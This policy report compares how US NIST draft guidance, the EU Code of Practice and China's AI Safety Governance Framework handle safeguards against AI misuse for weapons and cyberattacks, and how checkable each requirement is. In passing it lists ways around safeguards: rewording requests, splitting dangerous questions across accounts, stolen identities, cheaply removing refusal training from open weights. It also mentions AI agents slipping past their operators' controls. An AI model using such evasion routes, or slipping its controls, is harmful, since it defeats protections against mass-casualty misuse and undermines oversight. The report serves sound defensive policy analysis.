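# Named safeguards or a duty to reduce risk: how US, EU and Chinese guidance treats AI misuse for weapons

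## The safeguards, the documents and the ways of writing a requirement

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods and write working code. Most people who ask for such help mean no harm, but a few might want it for making a chemical or biological weapon or for breaking into computer networks. The United States, the European Union and China have all published guidance asking developers to guard against such misuse. Guidance of this kind can name a protective measure for developers to use, or it can set a limit on the risk and let them choose how to meet it. The choice affects how well the guidance works and whether an inspector can tell if a company has followed it.

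In the RAND interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the American research organisation, called getting information out of a model one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

### The three documents

The main American text is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and usually cited as NIST AI 800-1. NIST's US AI Safety Institute wrote this voluntary guidance mainly for the companies that first build large general-purpose models that could cause serious harm. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also from NIST, opened this second draft to public comment from January to 15 March 2025.

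Its European counterpart is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act it supports is binding, and a provider that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

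China's text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its second edition, Framework 2.0, was published in September 2025. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), two bodies under the country's internet regulator issued it: TC260, which drafts many of China's technical AI standards, and the national computer emergency centre. The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers.

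So a company breaks no law merely by ignoring one of these documents, but they differ in the pressure companies face to follow them. The Commission can enforce the EU rules underlying the Code from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, requiring access to a model or recalling it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI signed this chapter alone. In China the pressure comes through standards. TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024, and four months later it had a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States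 would.

### The risk they address

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are usually abbreviated as CBRN. The documents' lists differ slightly. NIST covers cyberattacks alongside CBRN weapons, while the passage of Framework 2.0 that China Daily reports names missiles along with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

*Uplift* means how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools, so it depends on what those other tools are. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues compared people using a model with people who had "internet-only resources", in a February 2026 paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. NIST uses a similar concept, *marginal risk*, which is the additional or novel risk that a model introduces, and recommends counting existing AI models among the tools an attacker already has. By that standard, a new model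 could be far more helpful than a search engine and still add little risk, because a rival's model already gives the same help.

*Systemic risk* is a term of EU law, and help with weapons is one of several kinds. The chairs who drafted the Code said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the risk has to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and they doubted that the threshold would stay suitable.

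### Five safeguards and where they act

A developer collects text, trains a model on it, trains the model further to behave well, builds a service around the model and gives people access. Each of the five safeguards belongs to one of these stages.

The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes filtering with keyword lists and with automated classifiers that flag documents on weapons development or detailed methods of attack. But the same knowledge of pathogens is also used in vaccine research, and a model may still piece together a dangerous capability from harmless-looking documents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*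 (2026) also lists cost, filtering errors and the large number of languages on the internet as difficulties.

Refusal training acts on the model itself. Developers show it examples of harmful requests that it should decline, or reward it for declining them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these methods change the model's surface behaviour but not what it can do, so further training on a small amount of chosen data can undo them. NIST notes that even without such training, models will often comply if someone rewords the request or adds text to it.

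Output control is a filter or monitor that detects and blocks both harmful requests to the model and harmful answers from it. A second program, often a smaller language model, reads the exchange and scores it for danger. Users can get past the filter by splitting a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts or spreading the parts over several accounts. A strict filter will also stop legitimate scientists.

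The other two safeguards control who can use the model. Under staged access, the developer releases the model, or its riskier functions, to a limited group first, or only to that group. Know-your-customer checks (the term comes from banking) verify who a user is, and sometimes the user's institution and purpose, before the user gets access. Developers often combine the two, since a developer who wants to admit only biologists has to find out who is a biologist. But a company can also use either one alone. It can open a model to a hundred partners without checking any individual, or release a model to the general public and check every user's passport. People can get past identity checks with stolen identities, and the checks keep out people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

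Companies have adopted these measures unevenly. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found the standard forms of refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers in the safety frameworks of all its member companies. Data filtering and staged release appeared in some of the frameworks, and the Forum classed identity checks as experimental or proposed. In August 2026 *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report by the research institute GovAI, listed access control as a current practice, along with filtering, post-training and monitoring.

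Whether a safeguard survives the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, depends on where it acts. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters or access checks. The effects of data filtering and refusal training remain in the weights, but refusal training is easy to remove. Guerra's team tampered with several open-weight models and found that removing their refusal safeguards was, in her words, "pretty trivial and low-cost".

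### Three ways to write a duty

Suppose a city wants theatre audiences to escape a fire safely. It can require every owner to fit a fire door at the foot of the stairs. It can require that a full audience be able to reach the street within four minutes, and let the owner choose between wider stairs and fewer seats. Or it can require the owner to write a fire plan, keep it current and send a copy to the fire brigade.

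The door is a *prescribed safeguard*, a specific protective measure that the text requires. The four-minute limit is an *outcome-based duty*, which requires the owner to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by whatever means. The plan is a *process duty*, which requires the owner to assess, plan, document and report, whatever measures they then choose. An owner could meet any one of these and fail the other two. For example, an owner could install the required door but have stairs that are too narrow, or write a careful plan for a building that takes nine minutes to empty.

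The guidance mixes the three. One measure in the EU Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reproduces, commits signatories to "appropriate" safety mitigations so that systemic risks are "acceptable". This is an outcome-based duty with no numerical threshold. Earlier in the Code, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, which is a precise process duty. Framework 2.0 proposes, in the translation that Sheehan and Singer quote, to "ensure exclusion of sensitive [training] data" on weapons, which comes close to prescribing a safeguard.

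By the definitions above, three of NIST's seven objectives are process duties, although NIST defines all seven as "target" outcomes. The three are to identify potential misuse risk, to plan to manage it and to disclose how the organisation manages it. A company could complete all of them without reducing the risk.

### Five labels for the status of a safeguard

To compare the three documents on a common scale, this report gives each safeguard one of five labels in each document. The table illustrates the labels with invented sentences about know-your-customer checks.

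| Label | Invented sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Required | "Developers shall verify the identity of every user before granting access." | The text names the check, and a developer who skips it has not followed the text. |
| Required under a stated condition | "If tests show that a model helps novices make a toxin, the developer shall verify the identity of its users." | The same, but only once the condition holds. |
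| Named as an example | "Developers shall limit access to risky functions, for instance by verifying users' identity." | The text names the check, but another way of limiting access would do. |
| Left open | "Developers shall take appropriate steps to stop users from misusing the model." | The check would help to meet the duty, but the text does not mention it. |
| Absent | "Developers shall label images that the model has made." | The text neither names the check nor sets a duty that it would serve. |

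The last two labels are the easiest to confuse. A safeguard is absent only if the document neither mentions it anywhere nor sets a general duty that it could help to satisfy, so one broad sentence about preventing misuse changes the label of every unnamed safeguard from absent to left open. Where a text uses a softer verb, such as "consider", the measure counts as named as an example because developers remain free to decide against it.

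The labels describe how a document words its requirements for developers who follow it, whether by choice or obligation. They do not show whether the document is binding. A voluntary guideline can require its adopters to use a safeguard that a binding law leaves open.

### What makes a requirement checkable

A requirement is *checkable* when two competent inspectors with the same access would reach the same verdict. Both may correctly confirm that the theatre has its fire door, even though the building may still be very dangerous.

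None of the three kinds of duty is automatically checkable. An order to remove hazardous biological material from the training data prescribes a safeguard, but one inspector may accept a filter that another rejects because it lets through papers on how viruses enter cells. An outcome-based duty such as "risks must be acceptable" leaves even more to judgement. It would leave less if it came with a test and a pass mark, such as a requirement that ten trained testers, given a week each, all fail to get a usable recipe. Such a test might still not measure the danger that matters, and NIST concedes that methods for evaluating safeguards are still "nascent".

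One company safety policy graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists safety training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and filters on requests and answers. It received 25 per cent for precision because it gave little detail and did not tie the measures to any particular level of danger. An inspector could confirm from that policy that a filter exists, but would have no basis for deciding whether it was good enough. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes a similar looseness in EU oversight, where providers have considerable discretion and their biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

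The phrase "with the same access" also matters because some safeguards take more access to check than others. An inspector anywhere in the world can try to open an account and see whether the company asks for identification. Refusal training and output control look much alike from outside because the user gets no answer in either case, so an inspector may need the company's help to tell which one was responsible. To check data filtering directly, an inspector has to see the data or the records of the filter. Companies may not hand those over, least of all to a foreign government; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

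The way requirements are written matters to a company that sells one model in the United States, the EU and China. If the requirements are checkable, its lawyers can work out beforehand whether the model complies, and a test report that satisfies one authority has some chance of satisfying the next. If compliance depends on judgement, the same model with the same filters can pass in one market and fail in another without either inspector having made a mistake. The company then has to build for the strictest reading it can imagine, or keep a separate version and a separate file of evidence for each market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested when the EU Code came out that it might shape expectations of AI developers worldwide, in which case companies outside the EU will also have to work out what "acceptable" means.

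## What the United States documents name

American guidance is detailed but imposes no obligations, so it does not give companies a firmer standard than the EU's "acceptable." In the second draft of AI 800-1, NIST mentions all five safeguards and advises on when some are worth using, but requires none of them.

### How the draft works

NIST suggests practices under each of the draft's seven objectives, with recommendations for each practice and a list of documents that could show whether a developer carried it out. The practices are examples, for organisations to follow in a manner "they deem appropriate and proportionate to the risks". A developer can substitute its own practice, in which case NIST suggests keeping equally detailed records and explaining why the substitute works at least as well. A company that departs from the draft should therefore at least have a written reason, which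 could be of some use to an inspector.

NIST covers safeguards mainly under the fifth objective, which is to mitigate misuse risk before releasing a model. Practice 5.1 asks for safeguards "proportionate to the model's misuse risk" and recommends that developers gather evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. Under Practice 5.2, the developer estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If it is still too high, the developer decides under Practice 5.3 whether to change or delay the release. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep finding ways around safeguards after release. The margin should be larger where the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain.

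"Too high" here means above a limit the developer has set for itself. NIST suggests recording why the remaining risk fell "within the organization's risk tolerances", but does not propose a tolerance. One company could release a model while another withheld an identical model with the same test results, and both would have followed the draft.

The advice in Practice 4.2 on red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards, is more exact. NIST recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker and making up any shortfall, for instance with more access to the model. Since nobody can ask a red team to make a real weapon, the team often works on a stand-in task, and NIST recommends one that is at least as easy as the real harm. If a capable team fails at an easier task, an attacker will probably fail at the real one. An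 inspector could check much of this from the records, which should show who was on the team, how long they had and what access they got.

Deciding what is "proportionate" requires estimating the risk, and NIST works through an estimate in its appendix on cyberattacks. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20 per cent of an attacker's time. An attacker who needed ten hours per attack now needs eight, so they can mount five attacks in forty hours instead of four. If each attack does as much harm as before, total harm rises from a baseline *B* to 1.25*B*, and the risk due to the model is 0.25*B*.

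NIST doubts that real effects are so simple. The additional targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the figure, or cheaper attacks may attract new attackers, which would raise it. Two competent inspectors could therefore adjust the same test result in opposite directions and disagree about whether a safeguard is proportionate.

### The general list

NIST's Appendix B lists ways to reduce misuse of any kind, including four of the five safeguards. Developers can filter out training data that makes misuse more likely, such as biological sequence data. They can use refusal training and supplement it with training that makes refusals harder to remove or with "unlearning" methods that try to reduce a model's knowledge of harmful information. To control outputs, NIST suggests classifiers that monitor for misuse, with human reviewers where appropriate, and limits on users who try to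 get around the safeguards.

Two entries cover staged access. A developer can reserve a model's riskiest features for users who are less likely to misuse them. It can also release the model in steps, first through an interface on its own servers and only later, if at all, as downloadable weights. NIST recommends considering that order because a developer can withdraw a model it hosts but can do very little once the public has the weights.

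The list also covers measures outside the five safeguards, such as working with scientists to improve the screening of DNA orders. If nothing else is enough, the developer may have to delay the model's development. NIST warns that these measures vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should have empirical evidence before relying on them.

Appendix B, the draft's general list of safeguards, does not include know-your-customer checks. NIST advises giving risky features to lower-risk users but does not explain how to identify them. Identity checks appear only in the two later appendices, on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. NIST counts nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks but has no appendix on them. For those weapons, developers have only the general list, so the draft does not specify whether they should check users' identities.

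### Chemical and biological weapons

NIST comes closest to tying particular safeguards to particular dangers in Appendix D.3. After working out who might misuse the model and testing what it can do, the developer sorts the model's chemical and biological capabilities into three classes by how much legitimate use they have, and can set different conditions of access for each class.

| Class of capability | Examples of tasks | Access that NIST suggests |
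|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use: many legitimate uses, some potential for misuse | Reviewing literature, planning experiments, developing new protocols | Basic identity verification and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use: significant legitimate uses, serious potential for harm | Step-by-step laboratory instructions, troubleshooting, automating laboratory work, synthesising or designing toxic or infectious agents | Also verification of institutional affiliation, with enhanced monitoring |
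| Predominantly harmful: very few legitimate uses | Turning an agent into a weapon, spreading it, getting round biosecurity controls | Highly restricted access, with continuous monitoring and strong security |

Under this scheme, a student who showed an identity document could ask the model to review papers. To get help with a failed experiment, the student would also need to prove a connection to a university or company.

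Developers are free to ignore the tiers, which NIST offers as an example of how to limit access. NIST writes that mixed capabilities "may merit" the basic checks. Even if a government made the tiers compulsory, inspectors could disagree about which one applied. Developing a new protocol is in the mixed class and writing step-by-step laboratory instructions is in the high-impact class, but a model that writes out a new protocol does both. One inspector could therefore accept an identity check while another insisted on proof of affiliation. NIST suggests that mapping capabilities along an attacker's route may be more useful than treating each task separately.

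How strict safeguards need to be depends on whom they are meant to stop. NIST expects basic restrictions and user verification to address many chemical and biological risks because they keep out unsophisticated attackers. In its view, developers may not need the highest level of security for a model's weights unless they have identified a risk from well-resourced attackers.

NIST is cautious about data filtering and does not set a standard that a filter must meet. It says that leaving viral and toxin data out of the training set, combined with refusal training, "may help reduce some risks". But NIST too warns that a model may acquire the capability anyway, in this case by generalising from neighbouring areas of biology, and that legitimate researchers may lose useful help. Someone who steals the weights can also train the model on the missing data.

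NIST considers output control particularly important for the predominantly harmful class. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to evade the screening of DNA orders or how to disperse an agent, so blocking these requests does little harm. NIST recommends testing these controls against sophisticated jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

NIST also notes that all the safeguards in this field may have to be highly effective from the first day of release, because a biological attack could do so much damage. Developers usually strengthen their protections as they learn from a staged release, but even the first users of a sufficiently dangerous model could do serious harm.

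### Cyberattacks

Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity ask for much the same things, so their requests are hard to tell apart. An attacker can ask for help with a phishing email by calling it outreach, or look for a vulnerability in a program by posing as a developer who wants to fix it. NIST therefore advises developers to combine refusal training and request filters with other measures. It does not sort cyberattack capabilities into classes with tiers of access.

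One such measure is to require user accounts. A single question about a software flaw reveals little, but weeks of questions from the same account may show a pattern, and the developer can then block the account. NIST warns that security researchers may produce a similar pattern.

Another safeguard is to give defenders a head start. A developer can offer a model that is good at finding software flaws to verified organisations first, so they can find and repair some flaws before attackers get the same tool. This combines staged access with a know-your-customer check. How much it helps depends on how quickly the defenders act. NIST points out that organisations are slow to install patches and that many old systems no longer receive any. NIST does not suggest how long the head start should last, so a developer could follow this advice with a gap of two days or six months.

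Some protections work without judging who the user is. For example, a visible watermark on a generated video of a real person makes it less useful for deceiving people. NIST also asks developers to consider whether their security could keep out the attackers they are worried about, since an intruder who steals the model can bypass the access checks.

The mitigation part of the cyber appendix does not include data filtering. For a developer worried about cyberattacks, Appendix B has only a general entry on it, with biological sequences and sexual abuse images as the examples.

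### Labels and records

| Safeguard | Where NIST names it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | General list; both appendices on particular risks | Named as an example |
| Data filtering | General list; chemical and biological appendix | Named as an example |
| Staged access | General list; both appendices on particular risks | Named as an example |
| Know-your-customer check | Both appendices on particular risks | Named as an example; left open for nuclear and radiological weapons |
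| Output control | General list; both appendices on particular risks | Named as an example |

The tiers in Appendix D.3 list checks for each class of capability, but they are not requirements under a stated condition because NIST only suggests that a class "may" merit them. Output control gets the most support. NIST makes monitoring for misuse a separate objective and recommends that developers "build or procure" systems to detect misuse automatically, although a system can detect misuse without blocking it.

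The records are of more use to an inspector than the list of safeguards. For each practice NIST gives examples of what a developer could document. The ones that bear most directly on safeguards are:

- the criteria for matching safeguards to capabilities, and an explanation of why the safeguards are adequate (Practice 2.1)
- the goal of each red-team exercise, the team's expertise, time, resources and access, and a summary of the results (Practice 4.2)
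- the safeguards in place, and any evidence that they work (Practice 5.1)
- the level of access in each deployment, and the misuse risk the developer assigned to it (Practice 5.2)
- the reasons for deciding that the risk was adequately managed (Practice 5.3)
- how the developer monitors each channel through which people get the model, and how it judges whether the monitoring works (Practice 6.1)
- a public transparency report, which should include the criteria for filtering training data when possible (Practice 7.1)

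Two inspectors would nearly always agree on whether these records exist, and probably on whether the listed safeguards were running. They might disagree about the explanations of why the safeguards are adequate, because NIST sets no standard for a good explanation. NIST also accepts that some details are too sensitive to publish and that a company may share them only with national security authorities, so a foreign inspector could see only the transparency report.

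### What commenters wanted changed

NIST published the first draft in July 2024, and more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments. In its comment, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, asked NIST to provide technical guidance for every recommended practice and to label a practice "aspirational" where no such guidance existed.

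SIIA wanted the label because Colorado had already drawn on NIST guidance in its AI law, and it feared that other governments would turn voluntary practices into legal duties before anyone knew how to carry them out. It objected most to the fifth objective, under which developers should not widen access to a model unless they had adequately managed the misuse risk. Companies could set their own risk tolerance, but SIIA predicted that people would expect them to reduce the possibility of harm to zero. Developers of open models would find this hardest, since they have less control over how people use them.

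NIST did not adopt the "aspirational" label in the second draft, but it noted that the state of the science may make some objectives impossible to achieve fully, in which case the practices serve mainly to make progress towards them. The draft also had developers decide whether to modify or delay a release when they cannot manage the risk, which is milder than the wording SIIA had criticised. NIST's summary of the changes listed more emphasis on marginal risk, which SIIA had supported, and advice for open-model developers and other companies in the supply chain. The second draft also added two appendices on particular risks, and with them the tiers and the rest of the detailed advice on safeguards.

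SIIA worried that publishing how a company manages misuse could give attackers a roadmap, but this had less effect. NIST still recommends sharing details of safeguards, to the extent that this does not make them ineffective.

In their *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI (2024) recommended that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They also suggested that developers base release decisions on thresholds for what a model can do, each matched with adequate safeguards, rather than on comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold. Capability thresholds would be easier to inspect, because two people can repeat a capability test more easily than they can agree on the probability of an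 attack.

NIST partly adopted these proposals in its second draft. It recommends matching safeguards to anticipated capabilities and suggests documenting the reasons for a release decision, which could serve some of the purpose of a safety case. It does not adopt the safety case by name or set capability thresholds. Schuett and colleagues had also proposed adding "data auditing", a search of the training data for harmful material, to the example safeguards in Appendix B, but NIST left it out.

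Schuett and colleagues had less success with which models the guidance covers. NIST's definition includes models with tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of that size and type, and said it was unclear which of them performed well enough at dangerous tasks to count. They suggested including, for example, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. NIST kept the definition without adding a figure.

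The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation, called the second draft "a marked improvement" but asked for further changes. It wanted developers to consult independent experts, who have less stake in the result than employees do. It also wanted them to protect users' privacy while monitoring for misuse, for instance with methods that show developers only anonymised and aggregated information. Finally, it asked NIST to explain the purpose of each document it recommends, because vague or very general records often fail to serve their purpose. This last request matters for inspection because a developer could fulfil the suggestion in Practice 5.1 with a one-page list of safeguards and a paragraph about testing.

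Other groups were pleased with their influence on the draft. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier advice.

### What became of the draft

NIST appears never to have finished AI 800-1. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends in March 2025, when the comment period closed. By June 2026, NIST had issued AI 800-3, on the statistics of model evaluation, and AI 800-4, on monitoring after release, but its news page still listed AI 800-1 only as a second draft. NIST does not appear to have formally withdrawn or replaced it.

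The draft lost much of its political support early on. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft came out. The draft rests partly on that order, from which NIST took the definition of a dual-use foundation model. In June 2025, according to NIST, the Secretary of Commerce re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose later work includes evaluations of Chinese models. The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

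Under that name the centre has helped to write new guidance on a different problem. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents act without instruction and get past their operators' controls during training or evaluation. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is also considering a part of its incident-response guide on harm from misuse, which would help organisations after an incident. The unfinished draft remains the most detailed American text on choosing safeguards before release.

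### State laws and the White House accord

California's main law on advanced models, SB 53, imposes a binding process duty on large developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, apply mitigations and review whether those mitigations are adequate before deployment. Catastrophic risks include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

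California's SB 53 names none of the five safeguards. Instead, the state can fine a company that does not follow its own published framework. If a company promises to verify the identity of everyone who uses a model's advanced biology functions, two inspectors can easily agree on whether it did so. A promise only to "apply appropriate mitigations" would be hard to break, so the law gives a cautious legal department some reason to write vaguely.

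SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. If AI 800-1 had been finished, it would have been an obvious standard to include, and companies would then have had to explain publicly what they had done with its advice.

New York considered an outcome-based duty. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead follows California's approach of publication and reporting. New York inspectors will therefore be able to compare a company's conduct with its published documents, but will not have to decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

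The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that the six technology companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are arrangements for supervising the companies, which still choose their own safeguards.

A US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies set hazard levels for AI and specify the safeguards each level requires. It is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST's three classes of chemical and biological capability, each with its own tier of access, could serve as a starting point, but the agencies would still have to define the classes precisely enough that two inspectors would put the same model in the same class.

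### The contrast with synthetic DNA

The federal government has been more willing to impose duties on companies that sell biological materials. An article from *Science*, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, reports that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Sellers generally screen orders by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. An inspector can test this by ordering a prohibited sequence and seeing whether it arrives. Inspectors might still argue about which sequences to prohibit, but that is a narrower question than whether an AI company's safeguards are proportionate to its model's risk.

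## What the EU Code of Practice names

Unlike the American draft, the EU's guidance is based on a binding law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, Article 55 of the AI Act puts four extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

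None of the five safeguards appears among these duties. Article 55 also does not specify how far a provider must reduce the risk, and the word "acceptable" comes from the Code. Non-signatories have reason to read the Code too, because the Commission draws on it when assessing their alternatives, as GovAI points out.

### From the duty to a safeguard

Samwald and colleagues list four risks that every signatory has to analyse, even if it considers them irrelevant to its model: CBRN attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they could do.

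For each of these risks, the signatory defines *risk tiers*, levels of capability at which the danger changes. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can do now. In its safety framework, the signatory describes in general terms the safeguards it would need at each tier. It then tests the model, allows a margin for error and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

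Each signatory sets its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify both to the AI Office. One company could set its biology tier where a model answers troubleshooting questions as well as a trained technician. Another could set it where novices can complete a whole laboratory procedure with the model's help. Both tiers are measurable, but the same model could need extra safeguards at the first company and none at the second.

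The duty may not cover some models relevant to biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds the definitions in the Act and the Commission's guidelines too ambiguous to settle whether they cover models like ESM3, which is trained on protein data. The paper recommends covering such models because ESM3 could help with several steps in developing a biological weapon.

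### The examples in Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 obliges signatories to implement "appropriate" safety mitigations. These have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaks and further training meant to strip the safeguards out. Signatories also have to take into account how they release the model. A list follows, and it opens with the words "Examples of safety mitigations are". Because of those five words, a signatory can leave out any item on the list and still follow the measure. The entries closest to the five safeguards are:

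- filtering and cleaning the training data
- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests
- staging access, for instance by admitting only vetted users, widening access gradually or holding back the weights at first
- offering tools that other actors can use to reduce the risk

The remaining entries are less established techniques, such as quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour and ways for AI agents to identify themselves to one another.

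Samwald and colleagues illustrate the entry on data filtering with data that might teach a model to misreport its own reasoning, which is a problem of honesty rather than weapons misuse. A company could remove such data, keep every paper on toxins and still say it had followed the example. However, the entry's wording is broad enough to include filtering out hazardous knowledge.

In the Code, know-your-customer checks come up only through the phrase "vetted users". Vetting normally involves finding out who someone is, but a developer could vet a partner company by reputation and contract without identifying any of its employees. The label in the table below is therefore a judgement, and a reader who takes vetting to include an identity check would choose "named as an example".

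| Safeguard | Where it appears in the chapter | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Measure 5.1 | Named as an example |
| Data filtering | Measure 5.1, with an illustration unrelated to weapons | Named as an example |
| Staged access | Measure 5.1 | Named as an example |
| Know-your-customer check | "Vetted users" in Measure 5.1 | Left open |
| Output control | Measure 5.1 | Named as an example |

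These labels nearly match those in NIST AI 800-1. NIST gives much more advice on when to use each safeguard, with separate tiers of access for different biological capabilities. The EU chapter uses the same list for all systemic risks, so it does not distinguish between a model that helps with nerve agents and one that manipulates voters. But the list covers nuclear and radiological weapons as fully as biological ones, unlike the NIST draft.

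The robustness requirement may constrain companies more than the list does. For example, a developer that publishes the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities would struggle to show that refusal training alone was "sufficiently robust", because users can easily remove it. But Samwald and colleagues do not say how robust a safeguard must be.

### When an example becomes an expectation

A principle in the chapter's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, could give the examples more weight. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" them to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the systemic risk with something less advanced. The glossary defines *best practice* as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at a given time, and *state of the art* as going beyond that to the forefront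 of research, governance and technology.

If most large providers ran a classifier that blocks dangerous questions about pathogens, and accepted it as the best method available, it would be best practice under the glossary. A provider without one could still argue that its own method is appropriate, but it would need its reasons ready, because under Measure 10.1 signatories keep track of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, and give the AI Office those reasons on request. The classifier would still be only an example in Measure 5.1, but a provider would find it hard to defend going without one.

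This pressure is probably strongest for refusal training and output control, which were already standard among the Frontier Model Forum's members in mid-2025.

Restricted access may also be becoming an expected safeguard. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general purpose AI*, a legal commentary, discusses a model that Anthropic offered only to selected and vetted partners under its Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it did this to reduce misuse, particularly in cybercrime, and to give security systems time to adapt. The commentary argues that such a decision is more than a matter of corporate responsibility now that the Code is in place. If other companies follow, the next provider of a model with similar abilities may have to explain an unrestricted launch.

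But the principle is weaker than a commitment. The word "often" allows exceptions, and under the glossary's definition, either best practice or the state of the art can count as "appropriate". One inspector could therefore accept what competitors do while another asked for the latest research. The recitals also recognise alternatives that achieve equal or better results more efficiently.

An inspector would also have trouble establishing the state of the art. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. The state of the art also changes, so a model could pass a review in January and fail the same review in December because other companies had improved their safeguards.

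### The stricter rules on theft

Samwald and colleagues are much more specific about model theft, which the chapter covers separately in Commitment 6. Signatories start by defining a Security Goal, which states the attackers they intend to stop. These must include "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for attacks but no access to the company.

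Appendix 4 pairs each security objective with measures for achieving it. Signatories keep a registry of all the devices and places that store the unreleased weights. They encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security and store the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a dedicated security chip. They check at least every six months which people and programs may access the weights. Employees and contractors who could get access go through background checks.

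Signatories can depart from these measures, for instance because their computer systems work differently, but they have to adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in their report to the AI Office. A company therefore has to show that it has something equivalent if it keeps no registry of copies, but if it has no output filter, it only has to show that its safeguards are appropriate overall.

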